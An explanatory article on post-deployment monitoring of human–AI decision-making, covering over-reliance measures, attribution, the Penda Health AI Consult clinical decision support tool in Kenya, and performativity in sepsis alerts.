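# Monitoring how people and AI models work together after deployment: tracking outcomes and its limits

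## What is monitored after deployment, and with which measures

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system performs once an organisation has started using it. Before release, developers test a model by itself on cases whose answers they already know. After release, a person often decides what to do with the model's output, such as a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, a judge looking at a risk score, or a support agent reviewing a draft reply. The quality of these decisions depends on the person as well as the model, and it can change after launch even if the software stays the same.

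The whole working arrangement, or configuration, needs monitoring. It includes the model and its version, the interface and its thresholds, the people, their training and incentives, and the rules for who decides. A hospital that lowers the score at which an alert fires has a new configuration, even though the model is the same. So does a call centre that starts paying its agents by the number of tickets they close. A refinement is a change that an organisation makes to any part of the configuration because of its monitoring results.

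Accuracy figures for the model leave out most of how people and the model work together. In *From Accuracy to Readiness*, a proposal for how to measure human–AI decision-making, Lee (2026) describes people who had the right answer but switched after seeing wrong advice. Standard accuracy scores treat the model's output as independent of what people do with it, so they miss these errors. Such errors occurred in a study by Wang and colleagues, described by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. A language model's help with brain scans improved diagnosis on average but also led to wrong changes in some decisions.

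How much people rely on a model also depends on how skilled it is. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, cite experiments by Dunning and colleagues in which people tended to follow a highly skilled AI agent too readily and a weaker one too little. If that holds at work, people will check a better model less. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want evaluators to test the human–AI team as a unit. They cite work by Bansal and colleagues showing that maximising a model's accuracy can make the team perform worse, because people struggle to predict what a very complex model will do.

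### The monitoring cycle

Monitoring of this kind runs in a loop: log each case, link it to what happened later, compare, change something, check again.

Logging means storing the model's input, its advice and the person's final decision. Lee's scheme has six entries per decision: the right answer, the person's initial decision, the model's advice, the final decision, the person's stated confidence if there is one, and time stamps. It makes sense to add the model version and the threshold in use, because otherwise nobody can tell later which configuration was behind a given decision.

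The person's initial decision is the log entry most likely to be missing. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish sequential work, in which a person decides, sees the AI's advice and decides again, from concurrent work, in which the advice arrives with the case. Many real decisions are concurrent, so the log does not record what the person would have decided without the advice. An organisation can require people to record a decision before they see the advice, but this takes time, and people may then anchor on that decision.

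The form of oversight also limits what a log can contain. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026) distinguishes three forms. In silent deployment, or shadow mode, the model runs on live cases and the software stores its output without showing it to decision-makers. This yields evidence about the model but not about how people would use it. With a human in the loop, staff review each output, and their edits, overrides and later actions become evidence. With a human on the loop, the system acts first and staff review selected cases afterwards, so many cases have no human decision to compare with the model's.

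The next step is to link to an outcome, such as a readmission, a repeat complaint or a software failure, which can be slow. For a commercial model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, *Validation is not enough* (2026) gives typical waits of hours to days for a transfer to intensive care, days for a death, and days to weeks for the sepsis diagnosis itself, which depends on coding or a review of the patient's chart. In cancer screening, the wait can be years. Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a court can observe new offences only among the defendants it released, which is known as the problem of selective labels.

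The comparison may be with last quarter, another site or staff who work without the model. The findings are of little use unless someone has the authority to act on them. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more actionable when it was linked to a way of correcting problems. In their material, Cook and colleagues replaced a model and changed the rules that routed images to an algorithm, while Thomas and colleagues had consultants give second readings, traced the causes of errors and compared software versions.

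The last step is to check again, because a refinement can fail and the first diagnosis may have been wrong. Kim and colleagues, also in that review, showed that a successful model can appear to deteriorate. If it raises an alarm and staff intervene to prevent the event, the record shows an apparent false alarm. This effect of acting on a prediction is called performativity. A team that retrained its model on such records could make a working system worse.

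### Model, process and outcome measures

Monitoring only one kind of measure can miss a model's errors. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit organisation, describes a model that predicts which heart-failure patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. Data scientists checked its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who returned above a randomly chosen patient who did not. The AUC met the usual standard. The oversight committee then asked how often patients flagged as high-risk were readmitted, and learned that most were not.

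Both figures are model measures, since each compares the model's output with the truth without measuring what staff do. A process measure records what people do with the output, such as the share of flagged patients whom nurses call or the time between flag and call. IHI expects that a team will soon learn to ignore alerts if it gets ten high-risk ones in a week and only one or two of those patients return. An outcome measure records the result for patients, in this case whether readmissions fall.

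Process measures are quick and easy to collect because the software produces them as a by-product, but they are hard to interpret on their own. A falling override rate could mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking its output. Asking staff whether they trust the tool does not resolve this. Lee notes that users may report low trust but still follow the advice under time pressure, or report high trust but ignore it in critical cases. Kulveit and colleagues add that a team should check that a signal from the logs measures what the team thinks it does before optimising for it. If a manager rewards low override rates, staff will override less, whether or not the model has improved.

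### Agreement, over-reliance and under-reliance

The most useful process measures combine the log with the right answers. Write *a* for the model's advice, *h* for the person's final decision and *y* for the right answer, and read the upright bar as "given that". Then:

- agreement rate = P(*h* = *a*), the share of all cases in which the decision matches the advice
- over-reliance = P(*h* = *a* | *a* ≠ *y*), the share of wrong advice that people follow
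- under-reliance = P(*h* ≠ *a* | *a* = *y*), the share of right advice that people reject
- joint accuracy = P(*h* = *y*), the share of final decisions that are right

Lee's names for the middle two are accept-on-wrong and reject-on-correct.

In an invented clinic with 1,000 cases, the model is right in 900. Staff follow it in 880 of those and in 70 of the 100 cases where it is wrong, so they agree with it in 950 cases, or 95%. Over-reliance is 70/100, or 70%, and under-reliance is 20/900, or 2.2%. Joint accuracy is (880 + 30)/1,000, or 91%, provided that staff made the right decision in all 30 cases where they rejected wrong advice. That is always true when there are only two options, as Schoeffer and colleagues assume. With more options, staff can reject one wrong answer and pick another, so joint accuracy is at most 91%.

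Now the vendor ships an update and another 1,000 cases come through.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 950 |
| Right advice followed | 880 of 900 | 940 of 950 |
| Wrong advice followed | 70 of 100 | 45 of 50 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 98.5% |
| Over-reliance | 70% | 90% |
| Under-reliance | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Joint accuracy | 91% | 94.5% |
| Joint accuracy minus the model's own | +1 point | −0.5 points |

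Patients are better off, with 55 wrong decisions where there had been 90. But the staff used to add something to the model and now they subtract from it. The reason follows from the definitions that Schoeffer and colleagues give. The model's own accuracy consists of the right advice that people follow plus the right advice that they reject. Joint accuracy consists of the right advice that they follow plus the wrong advice that they reject. Take one from the other and the first part cancels:

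joint accuracy − model accuracy = wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected

The accuracy people add by overriding the model is the rate of correct overrides minus the rate of incorrect ones, each as a share of all cases. Before the update, people made 30 correct and 20 incorrect overrides per thousand cases, a net gain of ten. Afterwards they made 5 correct and 10 incorrect overrides per thousand, a net loss of five. People improve on the model only if more than half of their overrides are correct, and that share fell from 30 in 50 to 5 in 15.

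The figures do not prove that the staff had grown careless. Suppose the update repaired 25 of the 30 errors that staff used to catch and 25 of the 70 that they used to miss. Staff would then catch 5 errors and miss 45. Over-reliance would be 90% even though they were as vigilant as before, because the remaining errors were harder to spot. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to give staff a fixed set of cases with known errors before and after the update, and see whether they catch fewer the second time.

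The half-point deficit also does not show that the clinic should drop the human check. Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, and the five errors that staff still caught may have been the dangerous ones.

### When nobody knows the right answers

Of these measures, only the agreement rate can be calculated from the log alone, and it reveals very little about joint accuracy. If a model is right in 90% of 1,000 cases and people follow its advice in 95% of them, they override it 50 times. Joint accuracy is 95% if all 50 overrides correct wrong advice, but 85% if they all replace right advice with a wrong decision. The log of advice and decisions could be identical in both cases. The model's 90% accuracy also can't be calculated without the right answers.

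So an organisation that wants to measure over-reliance needs the right answers for at least some cases. *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), which concerns AI tools that write up medical consultations, suggests a method that takes little extra work. For about 1 note in 20, the clinician writes a brief version before looking at the AI's. This also records the initial human decision that is missing from concurrent work, but the clinician's note can be wrong too, so it is a point of comparison rather than a right answer.

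Samples of that size can reveal gross or systematic faults, but they are too small to estimate over-reliance well. In the worked example, sampling 1 case in 20 gives 50 cases, about five of which contain wrong advice. At 70% over-reliance, staff would follow the wrong advice in three or four of those five cases, and at 90%, in four or five, so a single batch can't distinguish the two rates.

Where right answers come late or are too expensive to obtain, Lee suggests sampling, or proxies such as the number of disagreements and how often staff escalate a case. *Validation is not enough* lists other proxies for alert systems, including how often alerts fire and how long staff take to respond. These proxies can show that something has changed. But a team that reviews only disagreements will never find over-reliance, because by definition it occurs when the person and the model agree. In the example,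 the 70 harmful cases before the update are among 950 agreements, so reviewers have to check the agreements to find them.

### What it takes to credit the configuration

Measuring what the configuration achieved requires the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same cases under a different configuration, even when the right answer to every case is known. Let Y(A) be the outcome of a case under configuration A, and Y(B) its outcome under configuration B, which might be the old workflow without any model. The effect of A relative to B is Y(A) − Y(B), averaged over the cases. Each case goes through only one configuration, so one of its two outcomes is never observed. Attribution, which means establishing how much of an outcome the configuration caused, consists largely of finding a believable substitute for the missing outcome.

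For the clinic's rise from 91% to 94.5%, the substitute is the earlier period. This comparison works if the second thousand cases were no easier than the first and nothing else changed in between, such as staffing or training. A sounder method is to randomly assign cases to the old or new version over the same weeks.

Another substitute is Lee's "team gain", which is joint accuracy minus the accuracy of the same people's initial decisions. It needs no control group, but the people making the initial decisions know that advice is coming and may have lost some skill through long use of the tool (deskilling). They may therefore do worse on a first attempt than colleagues who never had the tool, which would make the gain look too large. The worked example includes no initial decisions. If the clinic's staff would have scored 93% unaided, the first configuration made them worse and the second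 made them slightly better, but readers could not tell this from the table.

The choice of outcome also matters. A clinic can improve the joint accuracy of its clinicians and AI model without improving its patients' health, if the extra correct diagnoses don't lead to useful treatment.

### How much of this organisations do

The widest survey of the problem is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops held in April and May 2025, one for federal agencies, one for outside experts and a large one for a NIST consortium. It reports over 250 attendees, though its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments and the content of the papers into six categories of monitoring: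 functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

Human factors, which covers how people and the system interact, had the longest list of difficulties. There is too little research on feedback loops between people and AI. Organisations know little about who their users are, what they intend and how their behaviour changes with use, and they make poor use of the usage data they already collect. Asking users directly is a burden, and one participant expected that only unhappy people would answer a pop-up survey. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that research may have neglected it. Participants also complained about the middle of the monitoring cycle. They wanted baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review, and one found it unclear what the plan was once an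 anomaly appeared.

That is testimony from interested practitioners, recorded in notes. It is good evidence of what they find hard, but it does not show how many organisations monitor anything.

Most attempts to count studies of monitoring after deployment come from medicine, and they find few. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records on clinical AI after development and kept 18, of which only a few described monitoring in live use, mainly in radiology and in rich countries. In a companion paper, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) looked at 25 earlier reviews. Those reviews consistently recommended monitoring after deployment but agreed little on methods, on the thresholds for action or on what to do when a model crosses one.

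Data on what clinicians do with the advice are even scarcer. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (2026), a systematic review, covered 11 studies, none of which reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that nearly all of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. This second finding deserves less weight because it comes from a short news item that does not name the review behind it.

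Patient outcomes are also rarely evaluated. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Three of the 1,357 had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

These counts cover only published work. A hospital that audits its own tools has little reason to write a paper about it, and El Arab and colleagues did not systematically search vendor documents or hospitals' internal reports. There is surely more monitoring than the literature suggests, but the few accounts from inside are not very reassuring. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service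 and found that monitoring plans and rules for stopping were among the less complete items at launch. The sample is tiny, and nobody formally tested whether different raters would score the deployments alike. IHI, drawing on a group of health-care leaders, says that most organisations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It also says that no off-the-shelf product can continuously track performance, break it down by patient group and detect drift, the gradual change in cases, model or use that alters results.

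Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, which concerns monitoring after a system has reached the market, creates some pressure to monitor. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes a way for medical AI to comply, with technical, clinical and organisational parts. The clinical part includes error rates, harm to patients and how physicians override the algorithm. The organisational part includes staff training and whether users follow the instructions. This is the paper's interpretation of the Article, and a narrower programme might also satisfy a regulator. The paper advises deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else provides, to settle in the purchase contract who monitors what. A vendor may hold the logs of the system's advice while the hospital holds the patient records, and calculating over-reliance requires both.

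## Primary care clinics in Kenya: a language model that checks clinicians' notes

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 primary and urgent care clinics in and around Nairobi, which together receive over 1,000 visits a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of academic training and a year's internship. In 2024 Penda connected a large language model to its electronic medical record to check clinical officers' notes for mistakes. It has since rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, and adjusted it many times in response to monitoring. Researchers have twice compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not.

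### How AI Consult works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five fields in the record: the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications. The software sends OpenAI's GPT-4o the notes so far, without anything that identifies the patient, and a prompt that describes Penda's setting, summarises the relevant guidelines and gives examples of each kind of response. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

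Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician can then still leave the decision unchanged.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a yellow response for a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. It recommended checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She finds the advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

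### Version 1 and its unused advice

Version 1, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, report that they used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations from July to September 2024, though use was rising and varied widely between clinics. Clinicians told researchers that they lost confidence when the tool suggested, for example, a drug they could not get. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, combined usage data with the accounts of 42 staff to study what influenced uptake.

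Clinicians also often opened the advice without using it. Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had consulted version 1, and in 62% of them the clinician changed nothing in response to the advice. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 (58%) of the 115 responses that the reviewers judged potentially harmful, but acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

The 58% is a measure of over-reliance, but some of the gap may be due to inertia. When the researchers re-examined the responses with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could follow that advice by changing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually required a change.

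Penda's own quality team had earlier scored 100 randomly chosen responses and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, as the later review found, the chance of finding none in a sample of that size would be about 1 in 3,000. So either the two groups of reviewers applied different standards, or the tool or its use changed between the reviews. An organisation that relies on a single in-house audit would not know whether its reviewers were applying a strict or a lenient standard.

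### What Penda changed, and why

Version 2 followed in January 2025. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) and Korom and colleagues describe what prompted the main refinements. Penda made some of them during the first month of use.

| What Penda noticed | How it found out | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians used version 1 in only about 60% of visits | Usage data | The tool runs automatically |
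| Advice arrived after clinicians had explained the plan to the patient | Testing | The model runs when a clinician leaves a field, instead of when the patient goes to the laboratory or pharmacy |
| Acknowledging one red alert could set off another | Testing | Acknowledgements no longer trigger the model |
| Red alerts fired too often for gaps in the patient's history | Testing with clinicians | A more lenient threshold for history |
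| Clinicians waited in case an alert was on its way | Testing | A green tick shows that the check is complete |
| Alerts asked for unavailable tests, or for children's blood pressure, which Penda does not routinely take | Clinicians' feedback | New wording in the prompt |
| Responses came too slowly to be useful | Shadowing clinicians at every clinic | Faster code, with an average response in under three seconds |

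Penda learned most of this by watching clinicians or asking them. The slowness did not appear in testing, because the delay grew with the number of simultaneous requests and only live use produced enough of them.

The thresholds are written into the prompt, so Penda changed them by rewriting definitions and examples. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or reach a diagnosis without them. The alerts about missing history were reasonable too, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how clinicians wrote their notes, so Penda lowered the standard to one that staff could meet. That may well have been wise, but it also reduces the number of red alerts without any change in care, which could look like progress to a team that measures its progress by red alerts.

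### The "left in red" rate

Penda's leaders chose the "left in red" rate as the main indicator for the rollout. It is the share of visits in which the model's last response in any category was red. When a clinician changes a decision after a red alert, the model checks the notes again and will probably return yellow or green if the change dealt with the problem. In a visit left in red, the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it, or read it and disagreed.

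A rate of, say, 38% is hard to interpret on its own, because some notes would end in red and others would not whether or not anyone saw the alerts. Penda had a comparison because it gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic and ran it unseen, in shadow mode, for the rest. The rate in the shadow group shows how often notes end in red when clinicians have had no help from the model. A change to the prompt affects both groups alike, so the difference between them still measures the effect of displaying the alerts.

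In the first weeks, from 30 January 2025, the two groups barely differed, and both left 35–40% of visits in red. The tool responded slowly, and its pop-ups did not always appear. Some clinicians did not realise how important a red alert was, and others wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound and concluded that the problem was low uptake by clinicians.

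Penda responded by coaching clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly advice, and training sessions went through real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert. Penda also sent each clinician in the AI group their own left in red rate and told them which tenth of their peers it placed them in. Many were surprised by where they ranked. By the end of the study on 18 April, the AI group's rate had dropped to 20%, while the shadow group's stayed at about 40%. But the clinicians with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had disengaged.

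Whether the coaching itself reduced errors is less certain. Physicians who rated the notes found 4.3% fewer treatment errors in the AI group than in the shadow group during the first month, before the coaching, and 12.7% fewer in the coached period. Korom and colleagues treat this as evidence for the coaching, but the margins of error overlap, and a rough test of the difference between the two published estimates gives a p-value of about 0.07. For errors in ordering tests, the effect was slightly larger before the coaching. By the coached period, Penda had also fixed the slow responses and rewritten prompts, and clinicians had gained a month's practice. Coaching only half of the AI group would have separated the effect of the coaching from the effects of these other changes.

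The logs also had gaps at first. Early in the rollout, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the model returned several red alerts. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because it was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged alerts. In the shadow group, a young adult with chest pain died after the model logged red alerts that the software was designed not to show anyone.

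### The 2025 study

Penda and OpenAI used the same rollout to study patient care. OpenAI funded the study, helped analyze and report the results, and chose the physicians who rated the notes. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. The study included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on history, tests, diagnosis and treatment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From 1 March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. Korom and colleagues also report that using the tool averted about one treatment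 error every 14 visits. Combined with the 13% reduction, this implies treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

Patients reported no clear benefit. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a doubtful measure of quality, because those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those given only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). People who leave with a prescription may feel well treated even if they did not need it.

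The better ratings came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the model ran many times.

### The 2026 trial

Four days after that study ended, a second comparison began in all 16 clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to the tool and 51 to the same record system without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

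The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as failures. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

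Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement to promote use of the tool, whereas Penda had coached and ranked clinicians in the 2025 study. The trial also used a newer release of GPT-4o. Because of these differences, readers can't infer from the trial whether the coached arrangement would have reduced treatment failures, or use the 2025 results to estimate what the tool achieves without coaching.

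The trial may also understate the tool's effect. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could pick up habits from one another. Version 1 had been available at every clinic in 2024, so many control clinicians had probably learned from it already.

### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw percentages are slightly worse with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio favors it. Both results have been reported publicly. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages, 2.2% and 2.0%, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

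The most likely explanation is that the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 to the tool group and 585 to the control group. If treatments fail more often at some clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, the group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures.

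An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go.

| | Clinic with sicker patients | Clinic with healthier patients | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |
| Without the tool | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) |

The tool cuts treatment failures by a fifth at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because three-quarters of its patients came from the clinic where more treatments fail. Adjustment avoids this by comparing patients within the same clinic. The trial's statistical model also allowed for differences between clinicians, so a few clinicians with unusually many failures would influence the adjusted result less than the raw one.

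Agweyu and colleagues publish the number of patients from each clinic in each group but not the number of failures, so readers can't confirm that this happened. The adjusted estimate is the better guide because the clinic mix was so uneven. It is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The 2025 study avoided much of the problem by randomising clinicians separately within each clinic.

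### Better notes or better care?

In the trial, as in the 2025 study, physicians preferred the notes of clinicians with the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But the two groups did not differ detectably in correct use of antibiotics, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or referrals of malnourished children, though some of these comparisons involved fewer than 400 patients. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

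One possible reason is that reviewers see only what the clinician wrote, and a well-documented decision can look like a better one. AI Consult encourages fuller notes, and by the end of the 2025 study the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. Korom and colleagues also had two of OpenAI's models grade the notes. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's grading, compared with 12.7% in the physicians'. They acknowledge that this could be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it, because clinicians who spend weeks responding to one language model's feedback may write notes that another grades more favorably.

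*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician on site examined and treated the same patients and later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Outside physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly found the advice helpful, but they were only slightly better than chance at identifying which recommendations would bring their plans closer to the physician's.

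Those workers were trained differently from Penda's clinical officers and used a prototype, so the result does not apply directly to Penda. But it does mean that ratings of notes are weak evidence of better care unless someone also checks the patient. Penda could use the same design on a small scale by having a senior clinician re-examine a random sample of patients in both groups.

### What "left in red" counts

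The "left in red" rate measures compliance with the model. It is close to one minus the agreement rate, restricted to the model's most serious objections, so a fall in the rate could reflect either better care or greater deference to the model.

As part of the trial, a panel of Kenyan family physicians audited 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. They also judged whether the clinician was justified in following or not following the advice.

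| What the clinician did | Alerts | Panel judged this justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

These figures support Penda's decision to push the rate down, because the panel nearly always thought clinicians who rejected a red alert were wrong to do so. However, the panel could see the model's advice and may have been swayed by it, just as a clinician might be.

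The indicator may count a visit as resolved after only a partial change, because that can be enough to turn the model's next response yellow. Yet the panel considered 487 of the 573 partial responses unjustified. The indicator also can't detect over-reliance. Suppose one team acts on 800 of the 918 sound alerts and none of the 42 unsafe ones, while another acts on 758 sound alerts and all 42 unsafe ones. Both resolve 800 alerts, so they could have the same left in red rate. If Penda ranked clinicians by that rate, correctly refusing unsafe advice would lower a clinician's ranking relative to a colleague who accepted it.

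An audit of red alerts also misses errors that the model did not flag. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour with physicians' ratings. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended in red for treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. The colour was clearly related to treatment errors, but about a third of the visits marked green still contained one. For tests, the colour did not help predict errors, which physicians found in 29% of red visits, 33% of yellow and 31% of green. To use the rate of alerts left in red safely, a clinic would also need to review some green visits and some resolved alerts. It would have little reason to coach clinicians on the alerts about tests.

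### How many patients it would take

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. This was ambitious, because the tool had cut diagnostic and treatment errors by around 15% in the 2025 study, and many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, told the University of Birmingham that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes by too little to measure easily.

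If failures fell by the same 15%, the rate would go from 2.0% to 1.7%. The standard formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). With 0.020 and 0.017 this becomes

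n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0167) / 0.000009 ≈ 31,600

If the rate halved to 1%, the same formula would give about 2,300. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, so detecting a small effect requires a far larger study.

Patients of the same clinician also tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient adds less information than an unrelated one would. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5. That raises the number from 31,600 to 47,400 per group, or about 95,000 in all, ten times as many as they analysed.

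Penda could not get there just by running the trial for longer. The multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the similarity of their outcomes. A multiplier of 1.5 at about 90 patients per clinician implies a ρ of 0.0056. At 900 patients per clinician, the multiplier would be about 6, so ten times the patients would yield only two and a half times the information. Keeping the multiplier at 1.5 with that many patients would take over 1,000 clinicians, and Penda employs little more than 100.

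Detecting differences in rarer events takes even more patients. Hospital admission or death occurred in 14 patients with the tool and 17 without. Simulations for the trial team indicated that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

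A larger trial would also have to withhold the tool from half of its clinicians. Korom told Time magazine that the findings had changed what Penda expects as its standard of care, and that Penda probably would not want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. If everyone at Penda has it, there will also be no comparison group for the left in red rate. Mateen is working to bring the tool to other health systems. If they introduced it clinic by clinic in random order, the clinics still waiting could serve as the comparison group, and the additional clinicians would make a trial of the necessary size feasible.

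## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: outcomes changed by the alert itself

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Antibiotics and fluids work best early, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. A sepsis alert is meant to get patients treated sooner. Software reads each patient's electronic record about every 15 minutes, turns vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a risk score, and notifies staff when the score passes a threshold. Someone then has to see the patient and decide whether to order blood cultures, antibiotics, fluids or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

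Hospitals differ in whom they alert. At UC San Diego, nurses get the alert and decide whether to call a physician. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) prompts a clinician to confirm that the patient may have sepsis. Eleven hospitals in New Jersey send a broader warning of deterioration to a rapid response team, the critical-care staff who attend to patients on ordinary wards.

Performativity makes all of these arrangements unusually hard to monitor, because each event that staff prevent looks like a false alarm in the records.

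### A useful alert that seems to have decayed

Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. If nobody acted on the flags, 50 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would deteriorate. The model's precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, would be 50%. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flagged, would be 50 out of 60, or 83%. Now suppose staff act on the flags and prevent deterioration in 30 of those 50 flagged patients.

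| | Nobody acts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| All patients who deteriorate | 60 | 30 |
| Precision | 50% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 67% |

Half as many patients deteriorate, but the model's precision and sensitivity have both fallen. The model appears less accurate as staff get better at preventing sepsis. If they prevented all 50 events, both measures would be zero.

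A useless alert could produce the same log. If only 30 patients were ever going to deteriorate, the model flagged 20 of them, and the staff's response helped none of those 20, the hospital would also record 20 events among flagged patients and 10 among the rest.

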